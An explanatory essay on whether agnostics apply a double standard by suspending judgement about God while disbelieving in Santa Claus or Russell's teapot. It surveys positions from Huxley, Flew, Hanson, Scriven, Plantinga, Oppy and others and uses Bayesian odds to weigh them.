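# Is It a Double Standard to Withhold Judgement on Religious Claims but Not on Everyday Claims?

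## What it means to believe, disbelieve or withhold judgement

Many people neither believe nor deny that God exists. A typical one, here called Ruth, says that nobody can know whether there is a God, so she withholds judgement. When asked whether Santa Claus exists, however, she says "of course not", though she has no strict proof and has not searched the Arctic. She also believes there is milk in her fridge, although somebody may have finished it an hour ago. Some atheists say Ruth is applying a double standard because she requires certainty before denying God's existence but not for any of her other beliefs.

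Ruth's two answers do not contradict each other, since it could be true both that nobody can know about God and that Santa Claus does not exist. If she is inconsistent, it is in how she reaches those answers, because she applies some test to God that she does not apply to Santa Claus. Whether she does so depends on what withholding judgement means and on which God she is withholding it about.

### Agnostics, agnosticism and atheism

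In *Agnosticism*, the philosopher Graham Oppy introduces the possible attitudes to a claim with the example that his youngest daughter is engaged to be married. Before you read that sentence, you had never considered the claim, so you had no attitude to it. Now you have considered it, but you have no reason to think it true or false, so you suspend judgement. Oppy then reveals that he has no daughters. If you take his word for it, you now disbelieve the claim, meaning that you believe it is false. Suspending (or withholding) judgement is therefore something a person does after considering a claim. An agnostic is someone who has considered the claim that God exists and neither believes nor disbelieves it.

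Oppy uses "agnosticism" for that state of mind. Paul Draper, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atheism and Agnosticism* (2017), prefers to keep the word for the claim that nobody knows whether God exists or, in stronger versions, that nobody can reasonably believe either answer. Draper's usage is more useful for judging Ruth, because she both suspends judgement and makes a claim about everybody else.

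A person can suspend judgement without claiming that nobody can know. The philosopher Anthony Kenny, whom Draper quotes, wrote in 1983 that he could find flaws in the arguments he knew for God's existence and equally in those he knew against it. That may well justify Kenny in suspending judgement. It is a further step to say that no intelligent and well-informed person has a justified belief either way, and Ruth takes a step of that kind when she says "nobody can know". Oppy thinks such a step is hard to defend. Before he asks, Oppy suspends judgement about whether you had Weetbix, a cereal, for breakfast, but it would be absurd for him to conclude that you cannot know. The step is even harder to defend in God's case because if God exists, then God surely knows it and could let other people know it too. A person who is undecided about God ought therefore to be undecided about whether anyone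 knows, and Ruth would do better to say only that she herself does not know.

"Nobody knows" also does not imply "I should not believe". Some religious people, called fideists, hold that reason leaves the question of God entirely open but believe on faith, so they accept agnosticism without suspending judgement. Some atheists call themselves "agnostic atheists", and Draper takes them to mean that their disbelief is reasonable but falls short of knowledge. So if Ruth suspends judgement because nobody knows, she is relying on a further rule, something like "do not believe or disbelieve what you do not know". This rule is not specific to religion, so she would have to apply it to the milk and to Santa Claus as well, and maintain that she does know in those cases.

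"Atheism" causes similar confusion. In philosophy it usually means the claim that there is no God, and an atheist is somebody who believes that claim. Other writers, including the philosophers Antony Flew and Michael Martin, have used it for the mere lack of belief in God, which would make Ruth an atheist already. Draper objects that this broader definition counts babies, cats and rocks as atheists unless it includes further conditions. It also counts a person who thinks God's existence more likely than not but does not quite believe in it. Theodore Drange, in *Atheism, Agnosticism, Noncognitivism* (1998), also prefers the narrower definition, but he would count that person as a theist, since he reserves "agnostic" for people who do not lean even slightly to either side. The double-standard charge depends on the narrower definition, because Ruth already lacks belief in God and her critics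 say that she ought to go on to disbelief.

### Huxley's principle

The English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley invented the word "agnostic" in 1869, according to Clark University's *Agnosticism*, a guide to his writings. He belonged to the Metaphysical Society, a London debating club where most of the other members identified with some "-ism". In his essay *Agnosticism* (1889), Huxley wrote that he felt uneasy without a label of his own. He chose "agnostic" as a contrast to the "gnostics" of Church history, who claimed to know about the very matters he knew nothing about.

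Huxley described agnosticism as a method, but he stated it in several ways that are not equivalent. In *Agnosticism: A Symposium* (1884) he wrote that people should not say they know or believe a thing unless they have scientific grounds for it. In 1889 he asked only that they not "pretend that conclusions are certain which are not demonstrated or demonstrable". Only the earlier version restricts belief. Under the later one, Ruth may believe that Santa Claus does not exist, and even that God does not, so long as she does not claim a certainty she cannot support.

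Van Harvey, a scholar of religion, argues in *Huxley's Agnosticism* (2013) that this modesty makes Huxley's principle easier to defend than that of his contemporary W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Harvey thinks nobody could follow Clifford's principle, because we get most of our beliefs from the people around us without weighing the evidence for each. The contrast holds for the 1889 essays Harvey discusses, but in 1884 Huxley's position was much closer to Clifford's. Oppy finds even the modest version too strict. He is certain that he had Weetbix for breakfast because he remembers eating it, but he cannot produce evidence that logically justifies his certainty.

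Huxley used his principle against both sides of the argument about God. In *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874), he said he was not an atheist, because the ultimate cause of existence was a problem beyond his powers. He thought that philosophers who try to prove there is no God talk even worse nonsense than those who describe God's nature. Late in life, he wrote in *Mr. Balfour's Attack on Agnosticism II* that Reason might have created the universe, but that he saw no convincing evidence of it.

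Huxley, who invented the word "agnostic", wrote quite differently about demons. The Gospels tell of Jesus driving unclean spirits out of a man and into a herd of pigs, and Huxley declared that he utterly disbelieved in such spirits. He admitted in the same essay that he could not absolutely prove there were none, so his position on demons was the same as Ruth's on Santa Claus.

He had reasons, though. His knowledge of medicine persuaded him that "possession" was as natural as smallpox, and he thought the testimony for demons ridiculously weak. When a story appealed to people's love of marvels, he demanded corroboration "in exact proportion to the contravention of probability by the thing testified". The less likely the story, the more support it needs, though not absolute proof. A person who follows this one rule can firmly disbelieve one thing and suspend judgement about another, provided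 the two cases really differ.

### Which God, and whether anyone can check

Whether they differ depends largely on what Ruth means by "God". Much of the philosophical debate concerns an all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect creator of the world, whom Draper calls the "omni-God". The philosopher Robin Le Poidevin works with the less specific claim that some being is the intentional cause of the universe and the source of love and morality, which one can call broad theism. Francis Jonbäck, in *Default Agnosticism* (2021), makes the same distinction, using the terms "perfect being theism" and "source theism".

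A person might disbelieve in the omni-God, perhaps because there is so much suffering in the world, and still suspend judgement about broad theism. By Jonbäck's definition she remains an agnostic as long as she is undecided about at least one god and believes in none. Draper remarks that very few atheists are in a position to go further and deny every sort of god, since most have thought about only one or two of the many ideas of God that people hold.

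Drange imagines a philosopher whose answer depends on how "God" is defined. One definition is an all-powerful creator whose highest goal for human beings is that they believe his son died for them. The philosopher disbelieves in this God because such a being would probably have made sure that people believed this, and most do not. If "God" means only a powerful being who created the universe, the philosopher finds the evidence insufficient and suspends judgement.

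The claim that the God with the goal exists is testable, because we should expect to observe different things depending on whether he exists. A claim is untestable if its truth or falsity makes no difference to anything we could observe. The claim that Drange's bare creator exists is nearly untestable, and it becomes fully untestable if we add that the universe would look the same to us without any creator. Most everyday claims are testable, as Ruth's is when she can open the fridge.

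### Degrees of confidence

Belief, disbelief and suspension of judgement are all-or-nothing attitudes, but people also hold claims more or less strongly. Philosophers measure this strength with a probability from 0 to 1, where 1 is certainty that the claim is true and 0 is certainty that it is false. Oppy puts suspended judgement at roughly 0.5, though whether suspending judgement is the same as having middling confidence is open to dispute. Ruth might be 0.95 confident that there is milk in the fridge. Her confidence that Santa Claus exists is so close to 0 that she never considers the possibility.

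Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a person's confidence. It is simplest in terms of odds. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance that a claim is true for every four that it is false, which is a probability of one in five, or 20%. The probability that a claim has before the evidence comes in is its prior probability. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is then:

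new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose Ruth wakes up thinking the odds that it rained overnight are 1 to 4. She looks out of the window and sees that the pavement is wet. The pavement is wet on nine mornings in ten after rain, and on one in ten after a dry night, because a street cleaner has been past. A wet pavement is therefore nine times as likely if it rained. Multiplying the original odds by 9 gives new odds of 9 to 4, which is a probability of 9/13, or about 69%.

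Counting mornings gives the same answer. Out of 100 nights, it rains on 20, and the pavement is wet the next morning after 18 of those. It is also wet after 8 of the 80 nights without rain. Rain therefore accounts for 18 of the 26 wet mornings.

The starting odds matter as much as the evidence. If Ruth lived in a desert town where the odds of overnight rain were 1 to 99, the same wet pavement would raise them only to 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. She would be right to think that it probably rained in the first town and probably did not in the desert town, even though she used the same rule and saw the same evidence in both.

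The likelihood ratio for an untestable claim is always 1, because whatever we observe is just as probable if the claim is false as if it is true. Multiplying the starting odds by 1 leaves them unchanged. Philosophers disagree a great deal about what the starting odds are for claims about God.

Some atheists hold that Ruth should disbelieve in God just as she disbelieves in Santa Claus, or in Bertrand Russell's imagined undetectable teapot orbiting the sun, since she lacks strict proof in every case. Agnostics reply that she can apply one standard and still reach different verdicts, because the evidence and the starting odds are not the same for God as for Santa Claus. Some religious philosophers answer that believers are the ones facing a double standard, since their critics hold religious beliefs to a stricter test than any others.

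## The charge that agnostics demand proof only when the claim is religious

In two essays, Norwood Russell Hanson, an American philosopher of science who died in 1967, accused agnostics of changing their standard halfway through the argument. *The Agnostic's Dilemma* was reprinted in an Oxford University Press anthology in 1999. The other is the title essay of his collection *What I Do Not Believe, and Other Essays*, first published in 1971 and expanded in 2020.

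An agnostic such as Ruth first looks at the reasons for thinking that God exists and finds them too weak. She is treating God's existence as a question of fact, which evidence can support to a greater or lesser degree. But she then declines to accept that God does not exist because nobody has proved it, and the kind of proof she wants exists only in logic and mathematics. A mathematician can prove that there is no largest prime number by showing that assuming there is one leads to a contradiction, but no amount of evidence can prove in that way that there are no goblins.

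So if Ruth treats God's existence as a question of fact, she should judge its denial by the standard she applies to other denials of fact, which Hanson thought it would meet. If she instead demands strict proof, she has to take back what she said about Santa Claus.

Hanson was willing to believe in God if the facts supported it. The blog post *From Norwood Russell Hanson's What I Don't Believe* (2009) reproduces a passage in which he imagines an event that would convince him. Next Tuesday, just after breakfast, a thunderclap knocks everyone on earth to their knees. Buildings topple, the sky blazes with silvery light, and the clouds part to reveal a Zeus-like figure, towering like a hundred Everests, who points down at Hanson and announces that he exists. Nothing of the sort has happened, and Hanson thought the reasons believers actually give were poor.

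Hanson thought that finding believers' reasons poor was enough to justify denying that God exists, because people deny green goblins and the Loch Ness Monster on the same basis. *Default Agnosticism* quotes him as saying that one "simply evaluates the reasons certain believers offer" and shows that they are poor. Someone can deny that there is a monster in Loch Ness without searching the whole lake, because she thinks that floating logs and hoaxes better explain the sightings and photographs. *What's Wrong With God?* (1998) reports Hanson's general rule that, except in logic and mathematics, we can have no better ground for denying that a thing exists than the lack of any good reason to think it does.

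### Why disbelieve rather than suspend judgement?

The philosopher Michael Scriven held that people without good reasons to believe in God should go further than Ruth, who simply doesn't believe, and conclude that God does not exist. Jonbäck quotes him as writing that atheism is "obligatory in the absence of any evidence for God's existence". Scriven compared the case to Santa Claus, arguing that the right response to a lack of evidence for such a being is disbelief and not "mere suspension of belief". According to the University of Colorado's course notes on *Michael Scriven's "The Presumption of Atheism"*, he also held that faith in something is well founded only if there is evidence for it. The Christian philosopher Alvin Plantinga complained that Scriven was excusing atheism from the standard he set for theism, since his rule requires atheism when neither side has any evidence.

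Robert McLaughlin tried to justify the step from no evidence to disbelief with Occam's razor, the principle that we should not suppose that more things exist than we need to. If someone told you that a three-headed hippogriff lives on the fifth planet of the star Vega, but admitted they had no grounds for saying so, you would probably reject the claim outright, although you have no evidence against it.

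Occam's razor has a strong version, on which we should deny that unnecessary things exist, and a weak version, on which we should only refrain from asserting that they exist. Scriven needs the strong version. McLaughlin adopted it for pragmatic reasons, but Jonbäck objects that a rule can be useful without leading us to the truth.

Believers will also cite religious experience and scripture as evidence for God. In an essay defending a weak form of agnosticism, Oppy sets these aside because they count as evidence only for people who already believe. He thinks the evidence that both sides recognise is compatible with many different possible creators. A reader could accept all of this without agreeing with Scriven, since evidence that leaves many creators possible also leaves it open whether there is one at all.

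### Russell's teapot and McGinn's dragon

Bertrand Russell's teapot is the best-known example of something that nobody can disprove and nobody believes in. In *Is There a God?*, Russell (1952) asked his readers to imagine a china teapot orbiting the sun between the Earth and Mars, too small for any telescope to detect. If he then said that it was presumptuous to doubt the teapot because nobody could disprove it, people would rightly think he was talking nonsense.

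Russell was arguing against religious people who thought sceptics had to disprove accepted doctrines. He held that we may doubt the teapot, and God, without having disproved either. That is no criticism of Ruth, who already doubts that there is a God. To use the teapot against her, a critic has to add that the reasonable attitude to it is disbelief. Internet Infidels' *No Case for Agnosticism* uses the teapot in this way, arguing that if we can't prove the teapot doesn't exist either, then our inability to prove that God doesn't exist is too weak a reason for agnosticism.

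Russell was more cautious than other people have been in using his teapot. In the same article he would not assert dogmatically that the universe has no purpose, only that there was "no shred of evidence" for one. He also thought that nobody could disprove a limited God who is doing his best. Internet Infidels' *Is a Sound Argument for the Nonexistence of a God Even Possible?* (1998) quotes him as writing a year later that he would be at a loss to find conclusive arguments against Zeus, Poseidon and Hera. The Dutch essay *Is agnosticisme een houdbare positie* includes his remark that he ought to call himself an agnostic but was for all practical purposes an atheist. He did not have a double standard about conclusive proof, at least, because he admitted that he had no such proof against Zeus either.

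Russell also offered an explanation of why the teapot strikes people as so much sillier than God. He thought that if ancient books described the teapot and teachers instilled belief in it at school, people would send anyone who doubted it to a psychiatrist or, in earlier times, to the Inquisition. On this view, Ruth takes God more seriously than the teapot because the people around her do, and Russell did not think a belief's popularity made it reasonable.

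In his essay *Why I am an Atheist*, posted in January 2010, Colin McGinn describes Ruth's attitude as "selective excessive agnosticism". He does not object to suspending judgement when the evidence is fairly evenly balanced, as he thinks it is on whether the moon was ever part of the earth. Agnosticism becomes excessive when a person refuses to commit herself to anything, and selective when she demands the sceptic's standard of evidence for the claim that there is no God but not for the claim that there is no Santa Claus.

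McGinn gives several reasons for denying that Santa Claus exists. People made up the story to please children, searches of the North Pole have not found him, reindeer cannot fly, and parents are known to buy the presents. These reasons do not amount to certainty, but McGinn thinks the belief that there is no Santa Claus is no less justified than the belief that the earth orbits the sun. His other example is Draggy, a fire-breathing dragon in the next room that nobody can see, hear, touch or smell and no device can detect. Although nobody could have ordinary evidence against Draggy, McGinn thinks you would be entitled to tell whoever described him that they were making it up.

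The reasons for disbelief differ between the two examples. Somebody could have found Santa Claus, and nobody did. In Draggy's case there was never anything to find, so we have to rely on how unlikely the story is and how easily a person could invent it. So it matters whether God is more like Santa Claus or Draggy.

### The charge, step by step

The case against Ruth contains two arguments, one for the charge of inconsistency and one for disbelief in God:

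1. Ruth disbelieves in Santa Claus, although she cannot prove that he does not exist.
2. Her only reason for not disbelieving in God is that nobody can prove that God does not exist.
3. God and Santa Claus do not differ in any way that would justify asking for proof in one case only.
4. So Ruth has a double standard (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. If there is no good evidence that something exists, the right response is to disbelieve in it, even without proof.
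6. There is no good evidence that God exists.
7. So Ruth ought to disbelieve in God (from 5 and 6).

Premise 1 is true of Ruth and almost everybody else, though a thorough sceptic would say that she ought to suspend judgement about Santa Claus too. Premise 2 is false of many agnostics. Kenny, for example, suspended judgement because he found flaws in the arguments on both sides, not because he was waiting for a strict proof. For anyone who does give Ruth's reason, the dispute is about whether certainty is available and whether disbelief requires it.

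Agnostics who want to keep both of Ruth's verdicts dispute premise 3. They argue that God differs from Santa Claus and the teapot in ways that matter.

Premise 5, that we should disbelieve a claim when there is no good evidence for it, raises more than one problem. If we would expect to detect a thing, whether we should disbelieve in it depends on how thoroughly we have searched and how strongly finding nothing counts against it. If the thing would leave no traces, as with Draggy, it depends on how probable the claim was in the first place. Some philosophers also deny that a high probability is enough to justify belief or disbelief, so even if God's existence is very improbable, that may not justify disbelief.

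Religious philosophers mostly reject premise 6. Some say there is good evidence for God, and others say critics demand a kind of evidence for religious beliefs that they do not demand for other beliefs.

### Two ways to be consistent

Even if Ruth admits that she has a double standard, she does not yet have a reason to become an atheist. She could stop asking for proof and disbelieve in both God and Santa Claus, or she could ask for proof in both cases and suspend judgement about both. Similarly, a teacher who marks one pupil's essays more strictly than everyone else's can correct this by marking that pupil more leniently or the others more strictly. The unfairness alone does not show which marks were correct.

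Atheists recommend the first course, but they need premises 5 and 6 to show that it is the right one. McGinn seems to recognise this. After arguing that denying God is no more irrational in itself than denying Santa Claus, he asks what the reasons for denying God are and gives some, including the suffering in the world.

Few people have taken the second course. Someone once suggested to Jonbäck that he accept agnosticism about leprechauns, green goblins and hippogriffs. He found this hard, and thought that if a principle required it, there was probably something wrong with the principle. A person who demanded strict proof for everything would also have to be agnostic about everyday claims, because Ruth has no strict proof that there is milk in her fridge. An earlier article on atheism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that some people who are really atheists call themselves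 agnostics because they are sceptical about everything except mathematics and logic. To be consistent, they would have to be just as sceptical about the milk in Ruth's fridge.

In a less drastic version, Ruth could suspend judgement only about claims that nobody can check. She would still believe in the milk and disbelieve in Santa Claus, but she would be undecided about Draggy, the teapot and the hippogriff, as well as about a God who leaves no traces. Most people would find it odd to be undecided about the teapot. Being undecided about the hippogriff seems less odd, since nobody has looked at the fifth planet of Vega and we would not expect to have heard about its animals.

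Critics of agnosticism rely heavily on this sense of oddness. It may well be reliable, but Jonbäck is right to ask for a principle that would explain it. Without one, we cannot tell whether it applies to God as well as to teapots.

### Flew's presumption of atheism

One candidate for such a principle is the "presumption of atheism", but its most famous form does not require anybody to disbelieve in God. Flew (1972), in *The Presumption of Atheism*, argued that the debate about God should start from atheism and that believers must make their case. They must first explain what they mean by "God" and show that the idea makes sense, and then give sufficient reason to think that such a being exists.

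Flew's model was the presumption of innocence in English law. A court begins by presuming that the accused is innocent, but more often than not the prosecution goes on to prove its case. Believers can likewise accept Flew's starting point and then try to prove theirs. The standard is not impossibly high, because Flew used "proof" as lawyers do, to mean any kind of sufficient reason rather than a strict demonstration.

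The atheism in question is the lack of belief in God. Flew called this "negative" atheism, as distinct from "positive" atheism, the denial that God exists. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, negative atheists include people who have thought about God a great deal and concluded that they do not have enough evidence to decide, so Ruth can be a negative atheist and still suspend judgement.

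Flew distinguished negative atheists from agnostics, who have already granted that the idea of God makes sense. If nobody produces grounds for believing in God, he wrote, the only reasonable posture is that of "either the negative atheist or the agnostic", whereas Scriven would have said it was disbelief. In Flew's comparison, a jury that finds the prosecution's evidence too weak returns a verdict of "not guilty", and it can do so without believing that the accused is innocent.

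Flew argued that believers bear the burden of proof because the debate is meant to find out whether we can know that there is a God, and knowledge requires grounds. Odoj (2014), in *Is "The Presumption of Atheism" in Fact a Neutral Procedure?*, replies that positive atheists also make a claim, so they need grounds just as much. She credits this point to Donald Evans's reply to Flew. She suspects that Flew singled out believers because he assumed, without saying so, that it is worse to believe in a God who does not exist than to deny one who does. People who favour the presumption of innocence similarly judge that it is worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one.

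If Evans and Odoj are right, Ruth can use Flew's demand for grounds to defend her suspension of judgement against atheists as well as believers. But her claim that nobody can know whether God exists is also an assertion, so it needs grounds. McGinn remarks that an agnostic may be as firmly committed to a claim of this sort as any believer is to God.

### Did belief in God ever deserve a hearing?

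*What's Wrong With God?* makes a different criticism of the atheists' case, that Hanson slides between two positions. One is that we have examined the reasons for believing in God and found them all inadequate. This would make God like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Phlogiston was a serious theory, and chemists had to investigate it before they could reject it. The more extreme position is that God's existence was never a serious possibility, which would make God like Santa Claus. We let children grow out of believing in Santa Claus instead of pointing out the absurdities, because we do not think the belief is worth arguing against.

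Hanson's rule fits the comparison with phlogiston, because we can apply it only after looking at the reasons people give. But his example of goblins suggests the comparison with Santa Claus.

Which of the two he meant makes a large difference to Ruth. If her critics rely on having examined the reasons for believing in God, she may simply disagree with their conclusion. She may think that the order of the universe is some evidence of a creator, and that nobody has offered anything comparable for Santa Claus. She might be wrong about the evidence, but she would be using the same standard as her critics. To show that she has a double standard without discussing the evidence, they have to maintain that the existence of God deserves no more consideration than the existence of Santa Claus.

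*What's Wrong With God?* explores how somebody might defend that more extreme position. Archbishop Ussher may have had reasons that were respectable in his time for calculating that the world was about six thousand years old, but nobody has ever had any reason to think that it began five minutes ago. Perhaps we may dismiss a claim without examining it, however many people believe it, if it has nothing in its favour, like the five-minute claim, or if it introduces strange beings that we do not need in order to explain anything.

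In the paper, the author recalls being asked, after Hurricane Gilbert wrecked much of the author's village, whether God or the Devil had sent it. The author mumbled something about not thinking of either as responsible for the weather. The author would like to dismiss theism in general as easily, but is not convinced that this is the proper attitude because the author finds the arguments for theism so complex and ingenious.

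## The agnostic's reply that God is not like a teapot or Santa Claus

To answer the charge of a double standard, agnostics have to say how God differs from Santa Claus. Similarly, a doctor who follows the same rule with every patient can send one home and keep another in hospital only if their conditions differ.

In *Default Agnosticism*, Jonbäck discusses a single standard that the philosopher Thomas Morris proposed for both cases. Morris held that a lack of evidence is a reason to deny a claim only when we are well placed to judge it, meaning that we would probably know of anything that counted in its favour. Ruth is well placed to judge whether a man in a sleigh visits every house on Christmas Eve. Morris thought that nobody is well placed to judge whether God exists, because the question is metaphysical. Jonbäck is less sure that this is true of the omni-God, who would most likely make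 himself known.

Morris's standard also has odd results. Under it, we would have to suspend judgement about McLaughlin's hippogriff, and another philosopher, P. J. McGrath, complained that the same is true of hobgoblins and leprechauns. An agnostic who finds this unacceptable has to look for a further difference between these creatures and God.

### What we already know about teapots

Sharlow, in *The End of the Teapot Argument for Atheism* (2011), replaces Russell's teapot with an oblong rock with two craters. Nobody has seen this rock, but it would be strange to deny that it exists, because space contains a great many rocks of all shapes. We have no direct evidence for the rock or the teapot. The teapot seems absurd because of what we already know about teapots. People make them on Earth and, as far as we know, nobody has sent one into orbit around the sun.

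Plantinga gave a similar answer in a 2014 New York Times interview with the philosopher Gary Gutting, which Theologie.nl reprints as *Is Atheism Irrational*. He argued that only a country with a space programme could have put the teapot there, that no such country would waste its money on that, and that we would have heard about it if one had.

Sharlow thinks the same is true of the other creatures that atheists mention. Leprechauns who behaved as they do in folklore would have left decent evidence after so many centuries. We also have no evidence for an undiscovered species of monkey in the Amazon jungle, but few people would be confident that there is no such monkey. Sharlow concludes that the teapot argument is circular when atheists use it against agnostics. It starts with an object that we already have reason to think improbable, so it cannot show that we should disbelieve in things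 merely because there is no evidence for them.

*Russell's China Teapot* (2012), by the Christian philosopher Peter van Inwagen, criticises the teapot argument. According to a reader's comment on the blog exapologist, his criticism depends on the claim that the teapot's prior probability is "essentially zero" and God's is not. The reader objects that philosophers have long questioned whether the idea of God is coherent, while nobody has questioned whether the idea of the teapot is. The reader adds that the teapot might also seem less improbable if philosophers had spent centuries devising bad arguments for it.

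This is a fair reply to the philosopher William Vallicella, whose view appears in First Things' *Celestial Teapots, Flying Spaghetti Monsters, and Other Silly Atheist Arguments*. He holds that God and the teapot are not on a par, because people can make a reasoned case for God and nobody has any reason to believe in the teapot. But a long history of arguments helps Ruth only if she thinks some of them have some force.

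An atheist can also say that we do have background evidence against God, such as a lack of design in nature or laws of physics that never seem to lapse. Sharlow replies that the case for atheism then rests on that evidence, and the teapot analogy adds nothing to it. He is right that the analogy cannot show God to be improbable. But Ruth's reason, that nobody can know, applies to the teapot as well. To use Sharlow's reply, she has to change her reason and say that God is less improbable than a teapot in space.

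Sharlow offers some support for that. Anyone who believes in an orbiting teapot might just as well believe in an orbiting trellis, seesaw or breadbox, so none of these can be very probable. He thinks God is less arbitrary, because great knowledge and goodness are relevant to being the source of the universe or a perfect being. But Oppy, in *Weak Agnosticism Defended*, describes other beings who would do quite well as creators of the universe. They might not know everything about the arithmetic of infinite numbers, for example, or care whether we suffer. Sharlow's point therefore supports the idea of some creator or other more than it supports the omni-God.

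Sharlow also argues that atheists can't rescue the comparison by imagining leprechauns who leave no traces, since those would not be the leprechauns of folklore. He accepts that a God who performs massive miracles is open to such comparisons, but he thinks conventional theism escapes them if God intervenes only sporadically. The rule he applies to leprechauns ought to apply to God too, and believers who give this reply may no longer be describing the God who parted the Red Sea.

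### Does an atheist need another explanation of the universe?

Someone who denies that a teapot is in orbit can agree with a believer in the teapot about everything else. Garvey (2010), in *Absence of evidence, evidence of absence and the atheist's teapot*, argues that an atheist cannot agree with a theist about everything except God. Theists say that the universe exists, and is as it is, because of God. Atheists are therefore committed to saying that it is as it is because of something else, or for no reason.

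According to Robbie's (2018) student review of the article, Garvey thinks that nobody could verify any ultimate explanation of the universe, including the view that it is simply a brute fact, because science cannot reach that far. Robbie suggests that atheists could repair the analogy by comparing the teapot with the claim that God explains the universe and arguing that this claim is just as improbable. Robbie doubts that they would succeed, since the evidence against the claim about God is much more open to dispute than the evidence against the teapot.

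Some atheists accept the commitment that Garvey describes and do not find it a burden. In Internet Infidels' *Position Eliminated*, the philosopher Keith Parsons writes that the failure of certain arguments for a creator supports the claim that the universe "needs no help to exist". In a book-length debate with Oppy, Kenneth Pearce argues that God, unlike a teapot, explains why there is something rather than nothing. Oppy replies that we should believe only in natural causes.

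The difference Garvey points out is real, but it does not mean that atheists must be able to explain the universe. A detective can rule out the butler without knowing who committed the murder, if she finds that he was in Paris that night. Without such an alibi, it would be rash to rule him out just because nobody has proved that he did it, especially if there is no other suspect. Similarly, atheists can reject God as an explanation without having a better one, but they need evidence against it or a reason to think it improbable from the start. Ruth has both evidence against Santa Claus and a better explanation for the presents, because she knows that parents buy them.

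Parsons claims less than Ruth's critics do. He says it is reasonable not to believe in God, and takes no position on whether it is reasonable to believe. Ruth could agree with this, since she does not believe in God either.

### An even number of stars

When Richard Dawkins was asked how he would justify a lifetime of atheism to God at the gates of heaven, he said he would quote Russell's complaint that there was not enough evidence. The Secular Frontier blog post *Plantinga on the Alleged “Irrationality” of Atheism* (2014) includes Plantinga's response that a lack of evidence is no ground for atheism. His example, which Hall's *Plantinga Interview* (2014) also quotes, is that nobody has good evidence that the number of stars is even, yet nobody concludes that it is odd. We suspend judgement, and Plantinga thinks the failure of the arguments for God could at most justify doing the same about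 God.

The number of stars is a counterexample to the rule that we should disbelieve any claim for which there is no evidence. There is no evidence that the number is even and none that it is odd, so under the rule we should disbelieve both claims. But if the number is finite, one of them must be true.

An atheist might reply that the rule applies only to claims that something exists. Oppy points out in *Weak Agnosticism Defended* that this does not solve the problem, because we sometimes know that one of several existence claims is true but have no evidence for any particular one. Suppose you know there is a pearl in one of two closed boxes. You have no evidence that there is a pearl in the left-hand box and none that there is a pearl in the right-hand one, but it would be absurd to deny both claims.

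Van Inwagen considered several ways of improving the rule, some of which appear in a course handout from the University of Notre Dame. Under one version, we should disbelieve a claim if we have no reason to think it true and it is highly improbable. That is sensible, but an atheist who relies on it has to show that God's existence is highly improbable. Another version covers claims that we have no reason to think true and that require something very different from what we know by experience. It would apply to God but not to the pearl. However, it would also fail to cover the teapot, which is a familiar object.

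A critic writing for Brewminate replies to Plantinga that the prior probability of an even number of stars is nothing like the prior probability of God. Bayes' rule covers how to respond to evidence we have, but Eva and Hartmann point out that it includes no standard procedure for responding to a lack of relevant evidence. The simplest course is to leave the odds where they were. The odds that the number of stars is even start at 1 to 1 and stay there, so suspending judgement seems right. If the odds of God's existence start at 1 to 1,000, they will stay there too, and disbelief looks much more reasonable.

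Plantinga and his critic could therefore both follow the same rule. They disagree about the starting odds, which the examples of the stars and the teapot cannot settle. Le Poidevin argues that these odds are roughly even for broad theism, because it is no more specific than its denial.

### One kind of God or every kind

The starting odds may also depend on how many gods a person means to deny. The philosopher Jeanine Diller distinguishes local atheism, which denies that one kind of God exists, from global atheism, which denies every kind. Jonbäck cites Diller to support the view that global atheism is difficult to justify, because it is true only if a very long claim of the form "this god exists, or that one does, or that other one does" is false. The global atheist also needs to know what qualifies as a god.

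Suppose an atheist has considered ten ideas of a sole creator, no two of which could both be true, and gives each a probability of 5%. She is 95% confident that any given one is false. But the ten probabilities add up to 50%, so she should be only 50% confident that all ten are false. The numbers are invented, but they show how a person could reasonably disbelieve in each god she considers and still be undecided about whether there is any god at all.

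Global atheists, however, need not consider the gods one by one. An engineer can reject every design for a perpetual motion machine without examining the drawings, because they all violate the conservation of energy. Oppy's claim that all causes are natural would likewise rule out every supernatural god, including those nobody has thought of yet. But the claim would need strong support. Many experiments confirm the conservation of energy, while no comparable evidence shows that whatever produced the universe, if anything did, was natural.

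The distinction is of limited help to Ruth, because the difficulty of denying every god is no reason to suspend judgement about a particular one. The possibility that something like a unicorn lives on another planet would not justify being undecided about whether there are unicorns in Hyde Park. If Ruth's neighbours worship the omni-God, she has to consider the evidence about that God.

### Whether everybody should suspend judgement

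Even if God differs from the teapot in a way that matters, this leaves open whether everybody ought to suspend judgement about God or merely that Ruth may do so. In *Weak Agnosticism Defended*, Oppy calls the first view strong agnosticism and the second weak agnosticism. He originally wrote the paper to defend the strong view, but David Lewis and other philosophers convinced him that it was hopeless.

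The case for strong agnosticism has two main assumptions. One is that we should suspend judgement between incompatible claims that the evidence supports equally well, and the other is that we can measure this support without relying on what any particular person already believes. Oppy's strong agnostic argues that the evidence available to everyone fits an uncreated universe as well as it fits a great variety of creators, so nobody should believe or disbelieve in the omni-God. On this view, each particular creator is very improbable, but it would be a mistake to conclude that there is no creator, just as it would be to conclude that every ticket in a large lottery will lose because each one is very unlikely to win.

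This reasoning applies to far too much. The evidence available to everyone also fits the hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago, complete with our apparent memories of earlier times, and the hypothesis that other people have no minds. A consistent strong agnostic would have to suspend judgement about whether there are chairs, tables and wombats, and whether there is milk in Ruth's fridge.

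A strong agnostic might answer that these hypotheses require me to think that I am special. If there are no tables, for example, somebody must have gone to great trouble to deceive me. Perhaps being reasonable simply involves not believing such things about oneself. Oppy objects that this principle is not evidence that everyone shares. Once strong agnostics appeal to something other than shared evidence, they have no good way to stop believers from appealing to the simplicity of theism, or from treating belief in God as a starting point that needs no support. He suspects that people find strong agnosticism attractive because they confuse the rules of debate with the rules of belief. In a debate we can usefully appeal only to what our opponents accept, but we may believe things that we could never persuade them of.

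Oppy prefers a conservative principle, taken from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, that a person may go on believing something unless she has a special reason to stop. She should give up a belief if she comes to think that her reasons for it are bad, but she need not give it up just because she cannot give reasons for it. For example, Ruth may continue to believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia even if she has forgotten where she learned it.

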